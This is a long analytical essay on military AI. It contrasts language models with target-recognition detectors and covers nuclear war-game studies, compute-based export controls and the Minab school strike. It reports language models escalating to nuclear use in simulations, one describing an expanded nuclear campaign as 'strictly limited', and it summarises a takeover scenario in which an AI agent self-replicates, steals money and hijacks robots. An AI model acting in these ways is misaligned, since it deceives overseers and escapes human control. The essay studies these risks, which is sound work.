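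In March 2026, days after the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran, Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett asked experts what they were watching in the war (*Key Questions on the Role of Technology*, 2026). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research group, answered that generative AI fabricates outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", and is unlikely to solve tasks unlike those in its training data.

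Khlaaf does not name the test, model or task behind the figure. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, an earlier paper by Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) that makes much of the same case, does not include the figure either. It would fit a result OpenAI reported in April 2025, when its o3 model, working without a search engine, got about half the answers right on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI had built that set from questions that an earlier model tended to get wrong. Khlaaf may have meant something else, but any figure of this kind depends heavily on who chose the questions. Getting half of a set of yes-or-no questions right is no better than guessing, whereas naming the right person or year half the time takes a good deal of knowledge.

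Khlaaf and Myers West's own point that engineers cannot establish safety in the abstract is the best argument against relying on such a figure. Aviation authorities, for instance, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no test for vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West are criticizing AI companies that offer high scores on general tasks as evidence that a model is fit for military work, but their argument applies to low scores too. An officer can't work out from a model's bad result on trivia questions how often it will misread an intercepted message.

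The burden of proof is still on whoever wants to use a language model for a military task. Safety engineers grade protective systems on four levels. The lowest allows a system to fail on no more than 10 per cent of the occasions when someone needs it, and the highest allows 0.01 per cent. A language model that was wrong half the time at its actual military task would fall far short of even the lowest level.

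The criticism applies directly to language models that help to choose targets. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, another expert in the article by Hendrix and colleagues, cites a *Washington Post* report that the Maven software, running with Anthropic's model Claude, produced hundreds of targets in Iran, with coordinates and an order of priority. An invented detail in such a list could kill people. Khlaaf and Myers West give an earlier example from Gaza, where Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, although these models are less accurate in Arabic than in English. Khlaaf also criticized the right kind of system in the AI Now Institute's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces*, where she objected that the US command for Africa was buying tools that "consistently fabricate outputs".

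The 50 per cent figure is irrelevant to an object detector, which doesn't compose answers to questions. Accuracy also means something different for a detector. When the drone flies over 10,000 objects, of which 100 are tanks, software that never raised an alarm would be right about the other 9,900, an accuracy of 99 per cent. The detector with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate is right about 9,891 objects, so it is slightly less accurate than software that finds nothing. Testers report precision and recall for this reason, and nobody can work out either from a chatbot's score on factual questions.

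Khlaaf's written statement keeps to generative AI, but elsewhere she has conflated it with target recognition. The AI Now Institute's *The Destruction in Gaza* quotes her as saying that "AI systems, and generative AI models in particular" have high error rates wherever precision matters. In a PBS interview, she began with language models that write emails, moved to their use in defence, and cited Maven's accuracy of "as low as 30%" as an example. That is Bloomberg's 2024 figure for software that looked for tanks in snow, but viewers would naturally have taken it for a language-model result.

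In 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West wrote that deep neural networks, a category that includes object detectors, cannot solve tasks outside their training data and so may fail in novel situations in war. In 2026 Khlaaf wrote nearly the same sentence about generative AI. The claim fits detectors well, as Maven's trouble with snow and jungle suggests. "Cannot" is too strong for language models, given the theorems they have proved, although success in mathematics is weak evidence of how they would perform in war.

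### Language models in simulated crises

War games that researchers run with language models are another common source of conclusions about "military AI". An influential early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models, all long since superseded: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. Each turn, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three opening situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 simulations.

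Every action had a severity score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. Among the four fully trained models, GPT-3.5 escalated most. Its average score in the neutral scenario rose from 10 to 26. Only 0.21 per cent of its actions there were nuclear, but the eight nations took nearly 600 actions in a typical simulation, so nuclear actions averaged 1.2 per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took one. Nuclear actions made up about 7 per cent of those taken by the raw version of GPT-4, which once gave as its reason "We have it! Let's use it."

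No model's escalation score fell significantly over the 14 turns, though most of the increases were not statistically significant either. Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and warn that the prompts' wording probably affected the results.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a real action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player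 knew.

The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages rest on small numbers. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its games against itself, so Gemini's 7 per cent is a single case, and the only deliberate choice of all-out war. GPT-5.2's two cases were accidents, although in both it had already chosen something extreme. Payne also reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, which is easy to misquote because signals include alerts and posturing as well as actual use. Perhaps the most worrying result is that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing badly.

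The most useful finding for anyone who wants a language model as an adviser is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A defence ministry that had tested it only in open-ended crises would have judged it cautious, even passive. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't completely separate their effect from that of other scenario details. Still, testing an advisory model both with and without time pressure takes few resources, and these results are a good reason to do it.

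The rates are a poor guide to what a model would advise in a real crisis. Every game had a winner, and the players' instructions gave them personalities, one of which was unpredictable and fond of risk, so a model that played this character aggressively may have been following its instructions. Only models took part, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. Payne mentions an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. The models in both war games also made the decisions themselves, whereas an adviser's proposal needs someone's approval. Rivera and colleagues think this makes advice safer, but warn that people who depend on it may carry it out with little thought.

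Researchers in this field usually say which systems they mean. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) both name language models in their full titles, and Rivera and colleagues mention Project Maven only as a separate system that language models could complement. Summaries such as "AI escalates" leave out that the results are about language models.

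A drone's detector can't escalate in this sense. Its input is a picture, with no deadline or threat from a rival leader, so it would return the same boxes for the same picture on the last day of a crisis as on the first. An anxious commander might lower the confidence threshold and get more false alarms, but that would be the commander's decision. A detector could still help to start a war, for instance by labelling a fishing boat as a missile boat. Testers need thousands of pictures of boats to estimate how likely that mistake is, and they can't estimate it from simulated crises between chatbots.

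### From a general ability to a weapon in service

A model that designs a better drone produces only a design file. People still have to build the drone, fly it, repair what breaks, find motors and batteries for thousands more, and teach soldiers to use them. Forecasters who leave out these steps move too quickly from predictions about AGI to predictions about weapons.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, list "superweapons" that superintelligence, in the AI developers' sense of the word, might give to one state. These include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, next-generation drones, a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and a shield against nuclear missiles. They say that superintelligence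 would speed up all military innovation, but they do not at first explain how a state would get from the AI to any particular item on the list. A transparent ocean, for example, would need sensors that can pick up some trace of a submarine, however good the software that analyses their data.

Much later in the paper, they address part of this gap. They write that even if superintelligence designed a missile shield, how quickly a country could build it might depend on the factories it already had. They note that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War but Germany made better use of it in the Second. They also treat drones separately from general-purpose AI, as a more conventional weapon, and their main concern about drones is who makes the parts.

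The missing steps affect the paper's main proposal, that states should deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival projects. The threat makes most sense if the winner would gain a decisive advantage overnight. A cyberweapon might provide that kind of advantage, since it needs no factory. A missile shield would take years to build, in view of satellites, and rivals would have time to respond in less dangerous ways than attacking a data centre.

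A recent American drone gives some idea of the timing. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, writing in the article by Hendrix and colleagues, describes LUCAS, a long-range attack drone that US forces first used in combat against Iran. Its makers copied an Iranian design, took 18 months to develop it, and delivered it to the US command for the Middle East five months later, far faster than the Pentagon usually manages. If a general-purpose model had made all of the development ten times faster, the 23 months would have shrunk to about 7:

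18/10 + 5 = 6.8.

But development includes building prototypes and flying them. If half of the 18 months went on such work, and the model could not speed it up, the total would be about 15 months:

9/10 + 9 + 5 = 14.9.

That would still be a large gain, though far from a sudden one, for a cheap drone based on a weapon that already existed.

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) is more careful. Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation gave this testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, based on a paper he had written with Joel Predd. His five problems are a sudden "wonder weapon", a broader shift in the balance of power, help for amateurs who want to make dangerous weapons, AI systems that act outside human control, and the instability that a race for AGI could cause. His example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't retaliate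 in kind. He doesn't set out the steps from AGI to such an attack, but few are needed, and he began by asking what the government would do if a laboratory could create the equivalent of a million elite programmers at the touch of a button. He also told the senators that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it, and that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one. Autonomous weapons are not among his five problems, so citing him as a warning about killer robots requires a separate argument.

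*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, predicts that AI will exceed human abilities within about a decade and cause an "immediate and total" disruption of war. It calls AGI "the ultimate asymmetric weapon", but calling a general ability a weapon leaves out the steps needed to turn it into one. Immediate disruption is less far-fetched in one kind of conflict the article describes, in which AGI destroys a society's cohesion, because propaganda and hacking don't require manufacturing. The claim needs more justification for missiles and submarines, which have to be built.

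Khlaaf and Myers West argue the opposite, that AI is not a weapon and only supports or automates decisions. That fairly describes a detector or a model that sorts reports, but it is less convincing for a model that writes and runs the code to shut down a power grid.

### Skynet and the Terminator

People often merge the two machines of the *Terminator* films into one fear, though Skynet is a general intelligence that turns against its makers and the Terminator is an armed robot that hunts people. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*, a review of the sociologist Anthony King's book *AI, Automation, and War*, distinguishes them but dismisses both as "convenient distractions" from the software that armed forces actually use. King interviewed 123 insiders in the United States, Britain and Israel and concluded that hopes and fears of full autonomy are misplaced, because the armed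 forces are instead acquiring decision support for planning, targeting and cyber operations. RAND Europe (2025), in a study for the British government, complains more mildly that debate too often favours autonomous weapons or AGI at the expense of other topics.

King's interviews are good evidence about present-day armies, and they usefully correct the idea that those armies are full of robots. But the people who work with today's targeting software know what it does, not whether a far more capable system, such as the fictional Skynet, would stay under human control. Fear of losing control of such a system can be well founded even if it draws attention away from present harms.

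People who do fear a takeover often picture robots in it too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played senior national security officials and recommended a response. Hendrycks and colleagues tell a story in which one person releases a capable AI agent without safeguards. It copies itself to scattered data centres, steals money, breaks into humanoid robots, and uses them to spread biological weapons. This story gives more of its steps than the list of superweapons does, although it covers making the pathogen in only half a sentence. But the robots are civilian machines for warehouses and homes, so even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would not remove any of the steps. Hendrycks and colleagues add that other plans might rely less on robotics.

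Another route to losing control that they describe does involve armed forces. A force without AI would lose to one that had it, so governments hand decisions over to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take them back. Both autonomous weapons and software that plans supplies or assigns aircraft could be part of that process.

Autonomous weapons could also make a takeover easier in a more direct way. An AI system that broke into the network controlling thousands of armed drones would gain physical force. The added danger depends on who can send the drones commands and how well engineers have protected the link. People who worry about a takeover therefore have much more reason to care about the security of military networks than about how well the drones recognise tanks.

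### Opacity and over-trust

Critics who discuss both kinds of system together have a stronger case when they write about properties the two share, such as opacity. Nobody can read through a detector's millions of parameters and find out why it mistook a tractor for a tank, or through a language model's parameters and find out why it ranked one building above another. A lawyer investigating a mistaken strike would face this difficulty with either system.

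An officer using a detector at least knows that it gives no reasons, whereas a language model gives fluent reasons that may have had little to do with its choice. Payne designed his games partly to find out whether the models' stated reasons shape their decisions or merely accompany them. In one game, GPT-5.2 described its move as "controlled" and "strictly limited" after choosing an expanded nuclear campaign. An officer who read only that explanation might have approved the move.

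The other shared property is automation bias, which affects the users of both kinds. Khlaaf argues that it makes the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice. Suppose that a share *e* of the software's proposals is wrong and that people catch a share *c* of those errors. The share of all proposals that are wrong and still get through is then

*e*(1 − *c*).

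If 10 per cent of proposals are wrong and human reviewers catch nine errors in ten, 1 per cent of all proposals are errors that get approved. If reviewers catch only one error in ten, that figure rises to 9 per cent, and the human check has made almost no difference. The same arithmetic applies whether the system proposes a box around a truck or a paragraph about a suspect, so evidence of careless approval in one setting is a fair reason for concern in the other. Hendrycks and colleagues, who are far more enthusiastic about military AI than Khlaaf, also fear that oversight will shrink to reflexively clicking "accept, accept, accept". They suggest that requiring explicit human approval for the gravest attacks may matter more than having people approve every minor engagement.

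*c* still has to be measured separately for each system. An analyst can compare a box with the truck inside it in about a second, but checking a summary of 400 intercepted calls means going back to the calls. Khlaaf also argues that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must be too unreliable for decision support as well. That follows if people catch hardly any errors, but much less clearly if they catch most of them.

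Errors can also pass from one kind of system to the other when armed forces link them. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf describes targeting as a series of different algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. If three programs in a row are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73 per cent of the time. A language model's mistake can, for example, send a drone with an excellent detector to the wrong village. A critic who makes this argument has to show that the two programs are connected.

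Some of the errors in such a chain have nothing to do with neural networks. Khlaaf and Myers West cite an Israeli program that estimated how many civilians were in an area from the mobile phones connected to nearby masts. It did not account for people whose phones were switched off or out of power, or for children without phones.

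## Training compute as a measure of military danger

Since 2022, American rules on dangerous AI have relied mainly on the speed of the chips a country can buy and the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, known as training compute. Both measures are informative about general-purpose models but almost useless for judging software that finds tanks. Yet officials have justified such rules partly as a way to hold back an adversary's autonomous weapons. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that this reasoning rests on the mistaken belief that AI's risks to national security grow in proportion to the compute that goes into frontier language models.

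### Why regulators count operations

Gupta and Reddie, who work at the University of California, Berkeley, trace the belief to research on scaling. In 2017 researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed that a neural network's errors fall at a predictable rate as developers enlarge the network and its training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and several colleagues at OpenAI extended the finding to the kind of language model in use today. Each tenfold increase in compute, if developers spent it efficiently, multiplied the average error in predicting the next token by about 0.89. If compute grows by a factor of 10ⁿ, the error therefore falls to about

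0.89ⁿ

of its former value, so a thousand times as much compute cuts it by about 30 per cent.

The rule held over a very wide range, and models that predicted text better were usually better at translation and programming too. A company could estimate what it would gain from a bigger model before paying for one. Other researchers reported that some abilities appeared quite suddenly as models grew, which gave governments a reason to want advance notice of the largest training runs.

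"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) describes how a language model's errors in predicting text decrease as training compute increases. This relationship doesn't show which harmful tasks a model will be able to do. It also doesn't help much in assessing a target-recognition system, which needs training images from settings like the one where it will be used.

Compute was also easier to control than data and algorithms, which people can copy and send abroad in seconds, because advanced chips are physical objects that only a few firms can make. In 2020 Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University, argued that this gave the United States a lasting advantage. There was a precedent from the 1970s, when the US government restricted exports of high-performance computers to the Soviet Union. Because compute predicted general ability and officials could count chips, they used a threshold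 number of training operations as the test of danger. This is a reasonable shortcut for general-purpose models, but officials applied it to "AI" as a whole.

### Limits on chips and models

The Commerce Department's controls of October 2022 restricted exports of advanced chips to China. They gave each chip a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers it works with.

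A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. The most powerful version of Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and drones, scores only about 1,100. Link speed matters because developers train a large language model on thousands of chips at once, while a drone usually needs just one.

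The department gave broader reasons for the controls, saying that China was using such technology to build weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning and improve its autonomous military systems. Fast, linked chips help with simulating warheads and with training large models that could assist planners, but they have little to do with a drone that steers itself into a truck.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The stated reason was the harm such models might do, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by carrying out powerful cyberattacks. For models that learn mainly from biological sequences, the order set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Its drafters evidently knew that specialised data can make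 a much smaller model dangerous, but they made no similar exception for models trained on drone video or satellite pictures.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that let close allies buy chips easily, denied them to hostile countries and gave most others quotas. It also restricted exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the 2023 order a week later, and in May the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the diffusion rule too, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy.

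In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the 2022 formula, more than three times the limit. The following month, the Commerce Department began to consider applications for chips of this class case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

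Gupta and Reddie blame these reversals on the failure to define what counts as weaponising AI. Without a definition, nobody had to show that the danger had passed before relaxing the rules, and the debate became a negotiation over industrial advantage. A definition would have made the H200 decision harder to justify but might not have changed it, because the administration could have accepted that the chips would help Chinese cyber units and still preferred the revenue. The decision made little difference to drones, because firms that build visual guidance modules don't need H200s.

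### A tank detector and 10²⁶ operations

A mid-sized object detector needs about 8 × 10¹⁰ operations to process one image. Training costs about three times as much per image, because the software must also work backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter. The standard training set from COCO, the civilian picture collection, contains about 118,000 labelled images, and a developer might go through them 300 times:

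8 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 118,000 × 300 ≈ 8.5 × 10¹⁸.

The total is roughly 10¹⁹ operations, about 12 million times fewer than 10²⁶.

Ultralytics, the company behind YOLO26, has published the figures needed to check this estimate against an older family of detectors, YOLOv5. It trained them for 300 passes through the same COCO images. The medium version needs 49 billion operations per image and the large version 109 billion, which gives training totals of about 5 × 10¹⁸ and 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The estimate falls between them. Even a large error in it would matter little, because a detector with ten times as many operations per image, ten times as many images and ten times as many passes would still be about 12,000 times below the limit.

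A good gaming graphics card can perform perhaps 5 × 10¹³ useful operations a second on this kind of work. At that rate, it would finish the training in about two days but take more than 60,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Adapting an existing detector to military targets takes even less compute. One hundred training passes over the collection of 1,700 drone images that includes a class for tanks would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. That is less than 15 minutes on the same card, far less time than people would need to draw boxes around the objects in the images.

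For a language model, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. The base model of the Chinese system DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

| Training run or legal limit | Operations | Times below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a detector to 1,700 drone images | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 billion |
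| Mid-sized detector trained on COCO | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 12 million |
| 2023 limit for models of biological sequences | 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Base model of DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 30 |

The detector's total leaves out failed experiments, and a thousand of those would raise it to about 10²². It also leaves out the compute used to train any larger model the developer relied on, such as a big vision model that labeled the pictures automatically. Even so, the work could stay far below 10²⁶.

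Lowering the limit to 10¹⁸ operations would not solve the problem, because it would cover the tank detector but also software that counts cars or sorts fruit, and thousands of student projects. Training a detector takes the same number of operations whether the objects marked in its training pictures are tanks or tractors.

### Small models in Ukraine and a definition by effect

Gupta and Reddie's main military example is Ukraine, whose forces run models with millions of parameters on Jetson Orins. Gupta and Reddie say these models are about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models, and that the Orin has about a fourteenth of the power of an H200. Nvidia's figures support the hardware ratio, with 275 trillion operations a second for the largest Orin and 3,958 trillion for the H200, or 14.4 times as many. But a thousandfold difference between the models is too high, because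 Google has released a language model with 270 million parameters, only about 110 times as many as the smallest YOLO26 detector. Frontier models are much more than a thousand times the size of a detector.

Zhousidun is a dataset of Chinese origin that labels the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers so that a detector can learn to find them. A navy has good reason to worry about it, but training a detector on it would not require a restricted chip.

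Gupta and Reddie's broader argument is about the cost of destroying targets. If guidance software lets a unit hit a truck with one or two drones instead of eight or nine, the price of each hit falls by more than three-quarters. An adversary can then wear down expensive ships and aircraft with cheap weapons, without matching American spending on data centres. Gupta and Reddie conclude that the most consequential military uses of AI are task-specific systems, not frontier language models. Their examples support this conclusion for a war of attrition with drones, but much less for military AI as a whole. Gupta and Reddie themselves count cyberattacks and the design of chemical or biological weapons among the main dangers.

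One proposal is to define weaponisation by intention and effect instead of compute. Under this definition, AI is weaponised if someone deliberately uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or if it could immediately cause such harm, whatever its developer intended. It also counts as weaponised if it creates a decisive advantage in a conflict or materially helps to bring about any of these effects. The definition can therefore include a small detector, and it excludes a huge model that poses no credible risk of misuse.

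The definition excludes systems that would need substantial retraining. Gupta and Reddie contrast a crop-monitoring model, which cannot find military targets without such retraining, with systems that need only trivial modification. But by the figures above, 15 minutes of computing and a few days of labelling could turn a civilian vehicle detector into a tank detector. It is unclear whether that counts as substantial or trivial, so the definition is vague about one of the most common ways to make military AI.

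Gupta and Reddie want the government to test systems continuously on specific dangerous tasks, with the data and hardware specified for each test. A language model might have to write working attacks on deliberately flawed software in a closed environment. Testers would run a detector on degraded images and measure its precision and recall. If a dangerous task proved possible on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to revise its limits.

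These tests would measure the danger far better than a count of operations, but they might not help governments reduce it. A Chinese drone maker has no reason to submit its detector to an American laboratory, and if the tests showed that an Orin was enough to run it, the United States would have to restrict a type of chip that civilian robots use all over the world. For some detectors there may be no useful export control, except perhaps on the labelled pictures.

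### Surveillance and targeting below the limit

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) criticise the 10²⁶ limit over a different group of systems. These are foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, when armed forces use them for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. They argue that policymakers were so preoccupied with the hypothetical danger of AI helping someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that they neglected armies' existing use of AI to find people to attack.

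The limit made this neglect worse because almost no model had passed 10²⁶ training operations in 2024, so the 2023 order's reporting rules exempted the general-purpose models that armed forces were starting to use. The Biden administration restricted some military and intelligence uses of AI in a separate memorandum in October 2024, but it applied to American agencies and did not address the spread of the models to other countries.

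Personal data is the main worry in *Mind the Gap*. Companies train commercial models on vast amounts of text that include details of ordinary people's lives, and those details can help intelligence officers compile target lists. A US executive order restricts sales of bulk sensitive personal data to certain foreign countries, but it doesn't cover models trained on such data. Attackers can sometimes recover training data by querying a model, even without a copy of its weights. Khlaaf and her colleagues would therefore extend export controls on military data, remove personal data from the training of commercial models, and possibly keep military systems separate from those models.

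"Mind the Gap" cites Israel's targeting systems Gospel and Lavender as a precedent for error-prone predictions that led to many civilian deaths, while acknowledging that neither is a foundation model. The comparison is fair where the causes are the same, as when software infers a person's allegiance from patchy records and a hurried officer approves the result, but it doesn't provide an error rate for language models. The paper's proposed remedy, keeping personal data out of commercial foundation models, wouldn't have done much about Lavender, since an intelligence service can collect phone records itself.

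Critics who call the link between compute and capability false go too far. Among general-purpose models of the same generation, more compute usually does mean more ability. A compute limit fails as a measure of military danger because the harm depends on how a model is used. An old model that mistranslates a phone call in a war can get someone killed, while a far more capable one may be used only to draft insurance letters.

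### What chip controls can still achieve

Chip controls can be defended well without mentioning drones. The 2022 rule also referred to nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles, signals intelligence and electronic warfare. Much of that work involves enormous simulations or enormous amounts of data, and large general-purpose models can now help with it by writing code and reading documents. They can also find software flaws that an attacker could exploit. A country with fewer advanced chips can do less of this work.

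Chips also limit how many copies of a model a country can run, even if its spies steal the weights or its companies download them. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. That is more than twice what the mid-sized detector needs to search a whole picture. A cyber unit would need a data centre to run thousands of agents day and night, while the drone needs only its small onboard computer.

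AI companies' spending also suggests that chips still matter. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Critics reply that Chinese firms have trained excellent models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the controls. The controls therefore did not keep China from getting close to the frontier. But judging whether they slowed China down requires comparing these models with what the same engineers would have achieved with more and better chips, and neither side can settle that question with evidence about drones.

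### Frontier models below 10²⁶

Some frontier models now also fall below the 10²⁶ limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, states that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, though he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

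*Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives some of the figures behind his argument. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149. These differences came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The scores show that the error in predicting text, the quantity in the 2020 rule, is no longer a reliable guide to what a finished model can do. They don't prove that total compute has become irrelevant, because reinforcement learning uses compute too.

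In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish and says that Kaplan's figure for Claude includes the later stage. The post calls this very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because developers might soon train dangerous models on smaller, unmonitored clusters. A commenter pointed out that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶.

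A fixed limit becomes laxer every year if methods keep improving. Suppose that developers need only a third as many operations each year to reach the same ability. A model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would then take

10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

in 2026. A regulator who wanted to keep covering models of that ability would have to lower the limit at the same pace, and would include more developers each time.

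The federal government has stopped using training compute to identify models that need special attention. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register in June 2026, relies instead on classified tests of a model's ability in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

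This approach is close to what Gupta and Reddie recommended because it judges a model by what it can do, but it covers only one kind of ability. The best tank detector in the world wouldn't qualify because it can't break into a computer. Outsiders also can't check where the NSA has set the threshold. Compute is still useful as an early warning, because a developer knows roughly how much a model will need before training starts, while testers have to wait until there is a model to test.

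California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law counts later stages of training as well as the first, and developers do not have to publish a safety report for a new model whose total stays below the threshold. Legislators foresaw that the definition might become outdated, so they told a state agency to recommend updates every year from 2027. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards in November. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency and incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect California's choices to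 influence rules elsewhere.

None of this regulates military AI. SB 53 covers catastrophes such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and it excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, which would include lawful targeting by the US armed forces. The European Union's AI Act uses an even lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic" risks. But the act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether they are tank detectors or language models.

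## The Minab school strike and the question of whether a chatbot chose the target

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. Within days, reporters and politicians were asking whether an AI system had picked the school as a target, and many meant Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The evidence since then points mainly to an old entry in a military database. But Claude was part of the targeting software, and by late October the Pentagon had not published its investigation.

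Counts of the dead vary. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, while Minab's prosecutor put the total at 156. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, a *Guardian* essay of 26 March, gives one of the higher counts, between 175 and 180 dead, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

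### The first questions

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, traces the suspicion to two earlier stories about Claude, the reports that US forces had used it in capturing Venezuela's president and Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its use. According to Baker, most of the coverage soon focused on whether Claude had selected the school.

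Forty-six Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon about the strike. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the broader question of whether the military had used "artificial intelligence, including the use of the Maven Smart System" to identify the school, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Naming Maven helped, but a "yes" would still have explained little, because the Maven Smart System combines vision models, a language model and tools for ranking targets, and draws on databases that people maintain.

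Some of the coverage also brought in autonomous weapons. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* mentioned the Pentagon's fight for autonomous weapons in its headline, and Livingstone interviewed a Ukrainian drone developer who saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But a Tomahawk cruise missile does not look for targets. It flies to a location that people have programmed into it, though the developer may well be right that people trust semi-autonomous systems too much. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN mission concluded the United States had directed the strikes at the school building itself. The mistake was therefore in people's choice of building, and even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike.

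### The Maven Smart System in 2026

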